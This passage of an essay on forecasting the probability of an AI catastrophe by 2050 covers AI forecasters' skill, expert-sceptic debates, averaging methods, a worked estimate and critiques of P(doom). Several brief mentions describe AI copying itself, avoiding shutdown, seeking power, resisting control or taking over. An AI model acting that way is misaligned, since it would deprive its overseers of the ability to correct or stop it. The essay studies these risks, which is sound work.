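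So the best AI systems probably match the best people on this kind of question. The models in AIRO may be slightly worse because they are general-purpose. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that such models are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems.

### Why short-range skill may not carry over

The Metaculus Cup covers about four months. Hindustan Times also cites 2015 research in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as well as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away. But the end of 2050 is almost 30 times as far away as 300 days. Astral Codex Ten mentions only one study of 25-year forecasts, and all the forecasters in it were human.

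Rare events cause another problem, because the Brier score hardly distinguishes between small probabilities. If an event's true chance is 0.5%, a forecaster who says 5% will score only 0.002 worse on average than one who says 0.5%, which is a tenth of the gap between the scores of GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters. A forecaster could therefore overestimate the probability of every catastrophe tenfold and still do well on a benchmark made up mostly of ordinary questions.

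Testing forecasters on many rare events would be a better check. If a forecaster correctly gives each of 100 independent events a 5% chance, there is only a 0.6% chance that none of them happens. If the true chance of each is 0.5%, the chance that none happens rises to 61%. But the test would have to use other kinds of events, such as floods or coups, and skill at predicting those might not transfer to predicting AI catastrophe.

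AI systems have also struggled with conditional questions, which matter to anyone using their answers in a decomposition. Astral Codex Ten reports that they did significantly worse on these when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in 2025. Forecasters consulted for the post expected gradual improvement but didn't know whether AI was yet better than an average smart person.

Good forecasters may do unusually badly at predicting AI progress. They normally start from a historical rate and adjust it slightly, a method that has repeatedly led both people and AI systems to underestimate AI. Some experts reply that progress in different AI skills is correlated, so several years of surprises could reflect one large mistake. It is too early to tell who is right.

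Even enthusiasts hesitate to trust AI forecasts about unusual events. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander describes asking two systems about the chance of a US–China treaty that would slow down AI and use cryptography to verify compliance. They gave 1% and 2.2%. He didn't accept the answers because the question was unlike those on which the systems had proved themselves, though he admitted it was a bad look to reject their forecasts the first time they challenged his worldview. The question of whether there will be an AI catastrophe by 2050 is at least as different from the ones on which the systems have proved themselves.

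### When people discuss the risk for eight weeks

The 2022 tournament was meant to help experts and superforecasters converge, but *The Extinction Tournament* reports that they mostly didn't. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with an adversarial collaboration. The participants were eleven people sceptical about AI risk (nine superforecasters and two experts) and eleven experts worried about it. Over eight weeks they read, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31.

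The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. However, many participants didn't attribute their changes to the discussion.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about whether powerful AI will exist don't seem to explain it either. The sceptics' median probability that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100 was 90%, and the worried group's was 88%.

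Events before 2030 probably won't resolve the disagreement either, since answers to even the best questions would be expected to close only about one point of the 20-point gap. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown.

The groups disagreed much more about what happens after powerful AI arrives. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The worried group gave a 40% chance that, over the next thousand years, AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being. The sceptics gave this a 30% chance.

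The question behind those last figures covers a longer period and milder outcomes, so the figures show less agreement than they appear to. At a constant yearly rate, the sceptics' 30% over a thousand years would mean about 2.7% by 2100. That is more than 20 times their probability of existential catastrophe by then, so they must expect most of the harm to come later or to stop short of existential catastrophe. Any harm they expect after 2050 doesn't count towards a forecast to that date.

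The two groups disagree because they chose different reference classes. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans arrived. The worried group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted evidence of AI doing something dangerous.

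One reader of the results suggested that this difference may not be one of temperament, because anyone who predicts a break with history needs an argument for it, while those who expect continuity can point to the past. Another reader replied that an argument that doesn't persuade people with good forecasting records probably isn't good enough. That is a fair worry, though superforecasters' poor record on AI progress weakens it.

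### Evidence that would change their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute also looked for informative questions by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would noticeably change their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, *Conditional Trees*, 2024). It turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds.

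The score below compares what a forecaster expects to learn from each question with what she would learn from being told whether AI causes extinction, which would score 100%:

| Question | Average score |
|---|---|
| Does AI cause large-scale deaths, with an ineffectual response? | 6.34% |
| Do AI systems deprive many people of money, votes or movement by 2030? | 3.55% |
| How much revenue does deep learning bring in? | 1.68% |
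| Do developers have to spend over $5 million trying to stop a power-seeking AI by 2050? | 1.59% |
| Do pathogens capable of causing extinction become feasible? | 1.37% |
| Best of the popular questions from forecasting websites | 0.28% |

These forecasters would change their minds a lot if AI caused mass deaths, but the question of whether it will scores only 6.34% because they don't expect such deaths. The most informative question is whether AI has already killed many people, which is discouraging for anyone hoping for early agreement.

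Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting websites. The exact ratio isn't reliable, because it comes from quick judgements by only eight superforecasters. Experts tended to learn more from questions about whether researchers had succeeded in aligning AI, while superforecasters cared more about concrete harm. A major success or failure in alignment research could therefore change the experts' estimates but barely affect the superforecasters'.

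### Do sceptics know the arguments?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of beliefs. Some experts see AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, and others see it as an agent that may develop drives of its own. The first group knew less about safety research.

Overall, 33% of the experts had at most heard of the alignment problem, and 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek things like self-preservation. Field also writes that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, which doesn't match the survey's table. The most worried experts knew slightly less about standard machine learning.

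Field suggests starting by explaining the basic concepts. This might help, but the survey can't show that ignorance causes scepticism, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came from a single fellowship programme. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had studied the arguments for weeks and still put the risk at 0.12%.

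### Who gets asked

In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about his and Yudkowsky's book. Before and after the event, Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the audience how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median answer beforehand was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%. In 2023, AI researchers' median answer to almost the same question was 5%.

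The wording explains some of the difference, because the Harvard respondents had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. But they had also chosen to attend an event about why superhuman AI would kill everyone. After about an hour of talk, discussion and questions, the median rose to the 60–80% range and the mean to 56.9%. Among people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

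This audience is clearly not a random sample, and expert surveys have a milder version of the same problem, because people often go into AI safety out of worry about AI. Kestin and Soares point out that career choice could also bias AI researchers towards low estimates, since someone who expects AI to end in disaster may prefer not to build it. In the adversarial collaboration, the organisers picked participants because they disagreed, and found the worried experts through Open Philanthropy staff and the effective altruism movement. The 20% is therefore the view of worried experts, and is weak evidence of what experts in general believe.

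Low response rates can add to the problem. About 10% of the people Field contacted took part, a similar rate to AI Impacts' latest survey. Suppose a fifth of all researchers are worried about AI, and 20% of them reply, compared with 7.5% of the rest. The overall response rate is then 10%, but 40% of the replies come from worried people, twice their true share. If unworried researchers are more likely to reply, the survey understates the share who are worried.

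Superforecasters earn their title on short-range questions, many of which involve little change before the deadline. In the 2022 tournament, a rule that always predicted no change did at least as well as individual forecasters. Choosing people by this kind of record may favour those who expect little to change. That expectation is sensible for most questions about the next year, but it may also be why superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of matching the Olympiad's gold medallists by 2025.

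## Combining the methods into one estimate

A forecaster who has worked through reference classes, scenarios and chains of steps has several probabilities for the same event, and other people have published more. She can turn them into one probability in seven steps:

1. Write down exactly which event counts, and the deadline.
2. Take a prior from reference classes and update it on evidence about AI.
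3. Make a second estimate from weighted scenarios.
4. Check both against a chain of conditional probabilities.
5. Use vignettes to look for routes that the chain leaves out.
6. Average these estimates, allow for mistakes in the reasoning, and write down the result as her independent impression.
7. Move towards other forecasters to reach an all-things-considered probability.

She should leave other people's forecasts until last, so that they don't influence her independent impression.

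### Updating a prior

The forecaster can update her prior with the odds form of Bayes' theorem, as she did with the scenario weights. If the probability is p, the odds are p / (1 − p), and she multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, P(evidence | catastrophe) / P(evidence | no catastrophe).

Suppose her prior is 2.7%, or odds of 1 to 36. She then considers AI models' hack of Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. She thinks an incident like that had a 45% chance of happening by now if the world is heading for an AI catastrophe by 2050, and a 30% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so her odds become 1 to 24, or 4%.

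The hack moves her estimate by little more than a percentage point because alarming incidents are also fairly likely in futures that turn out well. A similar hack a month later should move it less, because by then she would expect more such hacks in either kind of future.

She should also update only on evidence she hasn't already used. The extinction of the mammoths is part of her prior, so it can't raise her odds again. And if she had the hack in mind when she estimated the risk in each scenario, she shouldn't also apply the ratio of 1.5 to that estimate.

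### Three ways to average

The arithmetic mean of several probabilities, also called a linear pool, is

p = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + … + wₙ × pₙ,

where the weights w add up to 1. The geometric mean of the odds multiplies the odds instead, with the weights as powers:

odds = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ.

This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds. The third common choice is the median.

Suppose four people put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5% and 20%. With equal weights, the three rules give quite different answers, and they also react differently when one person gives a more extreme estimate:

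| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% | 7.0% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| 0.0001%, 2%, 5%, 20% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| 1%, 2%, 5%, 80% | 22% | 7.5% | 3.5% |

The very low estimate cuts the geometric mean to about a tenth, while the median ignores both extremes.

The arithmetic mean is right when one person thinks one of several models is roughly correct but doesn't know which one. This is why the geometric mean was too low in Bates's simulations.

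*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a forum post, argues for using the arithmetic mean as the default for groups too. In its example, exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean of the odds gives every event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%, although one of them is certain to happen. Arithmetic means always add up to 100% in such cases. A commenter suggested scaling the results up to 100%, but then the probability of the first event depends on whether anyone asked about the other two.

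The geometric mean of the odds has a different advantage, which is that it gives the same result whether people average before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose two people give 1% and 20%, and then both see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. The geometric mean is 13.1% in either order. The arithmetic mean is 26.0% if they average first and 22.9% if they update first. The arithmetic results differ because the evidence was less surprising to the person at 20%, so she should have more than half the weight after updating. With that correction, updating first also gives 26.0%.

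The geometric mean often does better than the arithmetic mean when forecasters have different amounts of information. One commenter on the post simulated experts who all watch the same stream of evidence but stop at random times. The geometric mean beat the arithmetic mean across a wide range of settings. Extreme forecasts tend to come from the experts who stopped later and so know more, and the geometric mean gives those forecasts more influence. Commenters also point out that the geometric mean and the median have beaten the arithmetic mean on resolved Metaculus questions.

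But few of those questions were about events as unlikely as a catastrophe, and it is hard to tell a well-informed extreme forecast from a foolish one. Another commenter imagines nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth who wrongly puts it at one in ten. The arithmetic mean is about 1%, which would make the ticket worth buying. In a reply, someone else imagines ten people giving the same probabilities for catching a virus with a certain genetic sequence. This time the tenth person is right, having looked up the sequence and found that every variant of the virus behind COVID-19 contains it.

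A reasonable default for forecasts of AI catastrophe is to use the arithmetic mean of the probabilities when combining one person's competing models, and the geometric mean of the odds when combining forecasts from people who have thought carefully and each know some things the others don't. The median is safer for a large survey in which some people answered carelessly.

### Separate evidence and extremising

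All three rules give an answer between the lowest and highest estimates, but the correct probability can fall outside that range. In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, two experts start from a probability of 50%, collect independent evidence, and both end up at 25%. Each expert's evidence is 3 to 1 against the event. Together, the evidence is 9 to 1 against it, so the combined probability should be 10%. If both experts had instead started from 10% and risen to 25%, the combined probability would be 50%.

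The general rule for independent evidence is

odds = prior odds × (o₁ / prior odds) × (o₂ / prior odds) × … × (oₙ / prior odds).

Forecasters rarely know exactly how much of their evidence is separate, so they sometimes use a rough substitute called extremising. They average the forecasts, then push the result away from some baseline by raising the odds relative to that baseline to a power a greater than 1:

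extremised odds = baseline odds × (average odds / baseline odds)^a.

Extremising usually moves an average away from a baseline of 50%, but that baseline works poorly for rare events. The four estimates above have a geometric mean of 3.9%, and extremising it away from 50% with a = 1.5 lowers it to 0.8%. But if the four people all started from a prior of 1% and found reasons to worry, the baseline should be 1%, and extremising with the same a raises the mean to 7.5%.

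Extremising makes sense when the forecasters have separate evidence, or when their past averages have not been extreme enough. It has improved accuracy in some tests and not in others. Neither condition clearly holds for AI catastrophe, because forecasters mostly read the same arguments and nobody has a record of past averages for such events. A forecaster who doesn't know which prior the others started from should not extremise their average.

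### Counting the same evidence twice

Treating forecasts as independent when they aren't can produce a very confident wrong answer. Suppose the prior is 1%, and an expert panel, an AI model and a newspaper columnist all forecast 5%. If each had separate evidence, the formula above would give 59%. But if the AI model found the panel's forecast online and the columnist quoted the model, only the panel provides evidence, and the answer should be 5%.

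The same mistake can also be falsely reassuring. With a prior of 10% and three forecasts of 2%, the formula gives 0.07%, about one-thirtieth of each forecast.

Most of the available estimates overlap in this way. The experts on LEAP's panel know about past pandemics and the extinction of large mammals, and many have probably read AI 2027 or Carlsmith's report. AIRO's models can search for all of this and for the experts' forecasts. So a forecaster who takes the experts' 2% and updates it on the historical record counts that record twice.

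Averaging is less dangerous than multiplying, because an average never goes outside the range of the estimates. But it can still make the forecaster too sure of the result. If the errors of n equally reliable estimates have a correlation of ρ with each other, averaging them is only as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. For four AI models with a correlation of 0.8, this is 1.2. Suppose each model is typically wrong by a factor of three. The average of four independent models would typically be wrong by a factor of 1.7, but with this correlation it would be wrong by a factor of about 2.8. The correlation is a guess, but it is unlikely to be near zero for models that read the same web pages.

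A practical remedy is to group estimates that share sources, combine the estimates in each group, and then combine the groups. To decide whether two estimates belong in the same group, the forecaster can ask whether a different value for one would have changed the other.

### When the reasoning is wrong

A calculation gives the probability of catastrophe only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, add the other possibility. If A means that the argument is sound and X is the catastrophe, then

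P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is, the risk is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers never get retracted. Hospital staff make mistakes in about 1–2% of drug doses, even though lives depend on them. Audits have found errors in about 88% of the spreadsheets that organisations use.

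Arguments about AI are surely less reliable than hospital arithmetic, which matters most for extreme estimates. If someone calculates a risk of 0.01%, with a 5% chance that the argument is flawed and a 5% risk if it is flawed, the total risk is 0.26%, or 26 times the calculated figure. Very high estimates fall for the same reason. With a calculated risk of 95%, a 20% chance of a flaw and a 5% risk if there is one, the total is 77%.

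If the estimate is a few per cent, allowing for a flaw in the argument could raise or lower it. Ord and colleagues suggest estimating the chance of a flaw by considering whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model applies it adequately, and whether the calculations are correct. For AI, the theory might be that highly capable systems tend to seek power, and the model might be a particular list of steps from there to catastrophe. If the forecaster gives a 90% chance that the theory is adequate, a 90% chance that the model is adequate if the theory is, and a 99% chance that the arithmetic is correct, her argument has about an 80% chance of being sound.

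A second argument helps if it could be right when the first is wrong. Her reference classes, scenarios and chain of steps may all share the same mistaken idea of what AI will be like, so having three estimates doesn't make a flaw much less likely.

### How good the methods are

A forecaster also needs to decide how much weight to give each method. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, of existential hazards, reviewed 67 published estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard. They sorted the methods into ten types and rated each on rigour, handling of uncertainty, ease of use and usefulness to other people. These are their ratings for the methods closest to the ones used for AI:

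| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation from past events and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| One person's judgement | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured panels, such as Delphi studies | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
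| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

A Bayesian network is like a fault tree, except that each event can change the probabilities of others, which makes it better at handling common causes of failure. No method did well on every criterion. The same method can also produce very different answers. Beard and colleagues mention two estimates of the risk from laboratory work on influenza that used the same simple model but differed by a factor of more than ten million.

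Beard and colleagues found that all of the AI estimates they reviewed relied at least partly on subjective opinion, and they recommended more structured panels, especially for AI. Saeri and colleagues ran one in late 2025. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, this method limits the pressure to conform, but Beard and colleagues are less confident because participants may still adjust their answers to help the group reach agreement.

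Some researchers have proposed giving one panel the results of every method and asking it for an overall judgement. Beard and colleagues worry that this would blur the different perspectives, lose some of their insights and introduce new biases. A forecaster can reduce this problem by making each estimate separately and publishing them all alongside the combined figure, so that a reader who rejects one method can leave it out.

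Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute replied to the review in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020). He observes that the methods with the best results are generally the hardest to use. He also stresses that the probability of exceeding a threshold depends on how severe events are as well as how often they happen. Carlsmith's chain therefore needs an extra step for mass deaths.

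Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted a trade-off between rigour and ease of use but argued that researchers could easily improve both. This seems right for AI estimates, since stating the assumptions and keeping other people's forecasts separate takes little extra work.

### A worked estimate for 2050

The following estimate is mainly meant to show how the choices affect the result. Many of its inputs are made up.

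The event is an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by the end of 2050. It counts if AI directly causes the deaths, including when people use AI to design a weapon they couldn't have built without it. A war over control of the AI industry, fought with existing weapons, doesn't count.

The forecaster bases her prior on three reference classes, with weights of 70% for threatening inventions, 20% for other human species and 10% for large mammals. If half of the harm in the two species classes would come by 2050, the prior is 2.7%. Updating on the Hugging Face hack raises it to 4.0%.

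For the scenarios, she uses the four futures that combine fast or gradual progress with one or several leading actors. Using a 30% chance of fast progress and her own guesses about the risk in each future, she gets a 3.4% chance of catastrophe. She doesn't take the risks from LEAP because that would count its experts twice, once here and again when she moves her estimate towards those of other forecasters.

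She then checks these figures using Carlsmith's premises, up to and including the one about $1 trillion of damage, plus a one in ten chance that such a damaging failure kills a tenth of humanity by 2050. She uses a median arrival date of 2047 for transformative AI, because 2032 would fit poorly with her 30% chance of fast progress. This gives 1.0%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median LEAP expert expects AGI by 2050, if it arrives this century. Using 2050 instead would lower the result only to 0.9%.

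This chain covers only AI that seeks power. Her vignettes suggest adding 0.8% for biological weapons and 0.2% for failures and attacks that destroy infrastructure, for a total of 2.0%. If 30% of the risk comes from routes that nobody has imagined, the total becomes 2.0% / 0.7, or 2.9%.

Her three estimates are now 4.0%, 3.4% and 2.9%. They come from one person's models of the same event, so she takes their arithmetic mean, which is 3.4%. Their closeness should not reassure her much, because the same beliefs about AI influenced all three.

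She gives her reasoning an 80% chance of being sound and would fall back on 6% if it isn't. Her independent impression is therefore

0.8 × 3.4% + 0.2 × 6% = 3.9%.

It isn't perfectly independent, since she borrowed several of Carlsmith's probabilities and an arrival date from a survey of AI researchers.

Next she combines the other forecasts with the geometric mean of odds:

| Source | Median for 2050 | Weight | Reason for the weight |
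|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 2% | 50% | Large and recent panel |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.73% | 20% | Four years old |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 5% | 20% | Four years old, only 30 people |
| AIRO's AI models, 2026 | 6% | 10% | Probably repeat some of the others |

The result is 2.2%. She trusts these forecasters more than herself, so she gives them two thirds of the weight and her own impression one third. The geometric mean of odds gives an all-things-considered probability of 2.7%. This happens to match her original prior, but other choices would have given a different figure.

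### Which choices matter most

The table shows what happens when she changes one choice and keeps the rest:

| Choice | Alternatives | Independent impression | All-things-considered probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None changed | – | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Weights on inventions, other human species and large mammals | 90%, 8%, 2% or 40%, 30%, 30% | 3.3–5.2% | 2.5–3.0% |
| Risk if progress is fast | 2% or 40% | 3.5–6.5% | 2.6–3.2% |
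| Chance that a $1 trillion failure kills a tenth of humanity | 5% or 40% | 3.7–5.0% | 2.6–2.9% |
| Probability if her reasoning is flawed | 1% or 20% | 2.9–6.7% | 2.4–3.2% |
| Weight on her own impression | 0% or 100% | 3.9% | 2.2–3.9% |
| Which other forecasters she trusts | Only the superforecasters or only the AI models | 3.9% | 1.3–5.2% |

The choice of forecasters affects the final probability most, changing it by a factor of four. Her own inputs affect it less because other people's forecasts get two thirds of the weight. Of her inputs, the figure she falls back on if her reasoning is flawed has the largest effect on her independent impression, but it also has the least support.

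The table also leaves out the choice between a group's median and its mean. The forecasts from other people are all medians, and a mean can be much higher. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, it was more than three times the median. If using means tripled the forecaster's 2.2% to 6.6%, her final probability would be about 5.5%. If she kept the medians but used arithmetic instead of geometric means to combine the four panels with each other and with her own impression, her final probability would rise only to 3.1%. Most of the effect of averaging therefore comes from organisations' choice to publish medians, which a forecaster may not notice.

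Choices that move the estimate in the same direction can add up. If she takes the low alternative for all four of her own inputs and trusts only the superforecasters, her estimate is 1.0%. If she takes the high alternatives and trusts only the AI models, it is 7.5%, or 12% if she also relies entirely on her own impression.

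## Whether a single number should be given at all

The forecaster's 2.7% would have been 1.0% or 7.5% if she had made other defensible choices, so she might reasonably wonder whether to publish it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against doing so in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), which argues that governments shouldn't rely on such figures. They republished the essay with a new preface in October 2026, when P(doom) was getting more attention from policymakers than ever.

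### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A government that uses a probability to restrict people must be able to justify that probability to them.
2. A forecaster can justify a probability by induction from past cases, by deduction from a theory, or by a record of good judgement.
3. None of these works for the risk that AI ends humanity.
4. The published figures therefore mislead policymakers, who shouldn't base policy on them.

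The first premise comes from liberal political theory, which holds that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This matters most when a policy's burdens are heavy and fall unevenly. For example, a ban on releasing AI models that anyone can download would hurt the companies and researchers who use them, and they could fairly ask the state to justify it.

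Induction works for car insurance because insurers have records of similar drivers, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the reference classes for AI are far too different from AI to support a number. Deduction works for asteroids because astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to large ones, and physics gives a rough idea of how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* draws a similar contrast with John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish records in 1662 to work out that about 36 of every 100 children died before the age of six. Anyone with the same records could repeat his calculation, but nobody can calculate P(doom) that way.

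The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of AI extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure at least 100 times lower, even after months of trying to persuade each other. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found mostly speculation, such as the idea that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

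They argue that a good track record can't settle who is right, because scoring rules barely penalize people who exaggerate rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but the second never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts from each to be 95% sure that the first had the better Brier score.

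This figure overstates the difficulty because it assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, which lets luck outweigh the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough, or roughly 1,000 if every question were about an event with a true chance below 1%. Researchers could therefore detect this kind of exaggeration, but they would need many more questions about rare events than they have now, and skill on those questions might still not carry over to AI.

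Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because of how forecasts are scored. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who puts 0% on an event that happens, so they infer that an unsure forecaster should choose the higher end of her range. But her best answer under this score is the mean of her range, as they acknowledge in a footnote. If she thinks 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% are equally likely to be right, the mean is 0.37%. That is well above the middle value, but it isn't a bias, because it is also the probability she should act on.

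Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor complain that experts turn vague fears into precise figures, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that term only if the figure were about a thousand times lower.

Narayanan and Kapoor support numerical forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the AI forecasting panel LEAP. They accept that a unique event can have a probability, and they don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone. They also don't object to academics or companies estimating the risk of human extinction from AI. They want governments to adopt policies that would help across a wide range of risk levels, and they oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably make the risk worse.

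### Do governments need a better justification?

Governments often act on probabilities that come from judgement alone. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, American officials put the chance that he was there at anywhere from 30% or 40% to 95%. They had no theory of where terrorists hide and no useful set of past cases, but President Obama still had to decide whether to order the raid.

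Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that a raid abroad is different from a law that restricts a country's own citizens. But the first premise is hard to apply when doing nothing also exposes people to a danger they haven't accepted. Reasonable people can reject both the claim that the risk is 10% and the claim that it is negligible. One reader of the essay raised a related objection, asking how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI would increase the risk if the risk is so uncertain. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction. Many people would accept that as a political principle, but it doesn't follow from the unreliability of forecasts.

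The second and third premises also assume that a forecast is either justified or not, although Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the similarity of past cases is a matter of degree. In December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. By 11 February 2022 they gave 70%, and Russia invaded on the 24th. One success doesn't prove that they were well calibrated, but a government would have been foolish to dismiss their forecasts for lack of a formal model.

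Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* adds that a probability needn't indicate how much evidence lies behind it, since anyone who wants to know can ask. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin that you know is biased but not in which direction. The essay also claims that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. This is more doubtful, because the number depends on how she divides up the possible outcomes. An even split between catastrophe and no catastrophe gives 50%, but an even split among extinction, a catastrophe with survivors, and no catastrophe gives a 67% chance of catastrophe.

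### The number people already use

Ezra Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, thinks that policymakers rely on forecasts whether or not anyone writes them down. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), he points to congressional hearings where everyone assumes that the risk from AI is large enough to matter, but few say how large they think it is. With published figures, someone can say that she is more worried than the experts and explain what she thinks they missed.

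A government's decisions are a poor guide to how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. A government that rejects a safety rule may think the risk is tiny, that the rule wouldn't work, or that it has no right to impose the rule. This supports Karger's case, because stating the probability separately lets people see which of these they are arguing about.

Karger's comparison with inflation is weaker. American forecasters have answered regular surveys about inflation since the 1960s, and he would like a similar record for catastrophic risks. But inflation figures come out every month, so forecasters who are consistently wrong soon find out. Karger concedes that nobody knows how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events. He also accepts that policymakers struggle to use a "black box number" and find it easier to rely on analysts who explain the mechanisms behind a risk.

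He and his critics nearly agree on that point. Narayanan and Kapoor praise the 2022 tournament for publishing its participants' reasons, and want policymakers to ignore surveys that only add up researchers' answers. Their argument is a good objection to justifying an expensive restriction with a bare figure, but a much weaker objection to giving a figure along with its assumptions and the range of answers that other assumptions would produce.

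### Catastrophes and smaller harms

Narayanan and Kapoor write mostly about human extinction, but they also dismiss the tournament's figures for catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity. They worry that even a 1% risk on this scale would seem to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development.

The argument against giving a single number is somewhat weaker for catastrophe than for extinction. The historical record gives a rough rate for disasters of this size, people would still be around in 2051 to check the forecasts even if a catastrophe had happened, and the 2022 experts and superforecasters disagreed less about catastrophe than about extinction. But most of the objection still applies, because the historical rate doesn't cover AI and governments can't wait until 2051 to make their decisions.

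Some critics of P(doom) prefer a lower threshold than extinction. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that the debate has neglected plausible catastrophes in favour of far-fetched extinction scenarios. It cites a 2025 RAND study that ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads, although such a war could kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people.

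Harford sees more promise in forecasts of much smaller harms. AIRO's questions start at a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of losses. Events like these could happen soon enough to test the forecasters, and Harford thinks we might also learn something from them about larger risks.

Small AI disasters can't tell us much about the probability of a catastrophe by extrapolation alone. If AI disasters that kill at least 1,000 people happen once a decade, we should expect 2.4 of them by the end of 2050. If their frequency falls in proportion to the square root of the death toll, the chance of one that kills at least 830 million is about 0.26%. If it falls in direct proportion to the toll, as in Steinhardt's law, the chance is 0.0003%. An AI takeover might not follow either curve, since it wouldn't just be a bigger industrial accident. Small disasters are more useful for learning how AI fails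 and whether companies and governments respond well.

Harford also warns that an accurate forecast can be useless. A large mainframe maker once forecast the world's demand for computing power. The figures might have been exactly right, but its planners hadn't seriously considered whether people would do that computing on mainframes or on laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the risk of AI catastrophe was exactly 2.7% still wouldn't know whether to worry about bioweapons or about AI systems that resist control.

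### A range instead of a point

A forecaster who distrusts any single number can use a set of probabilities, which philosophers call an imprecise probability. Instead of 2.7%, she might say the evidence allows anything from 1% to 7.5%. She updates every probability in the set when she gets new evidence and evaluates each option under all of them.

She then needs a rule for choosing when different probabilities in her range favor different actions. Suppose a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 units, and a precaution would halve the risk but add a certain loss of 2 units. Her expected loss runs from 1 to 7.5 units without the precaution and from 2.5 to 5.75 with it. The precaution lowers her expected loss only if the risk is above 4%, which is inside her range of 1% to 7.5%.

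| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
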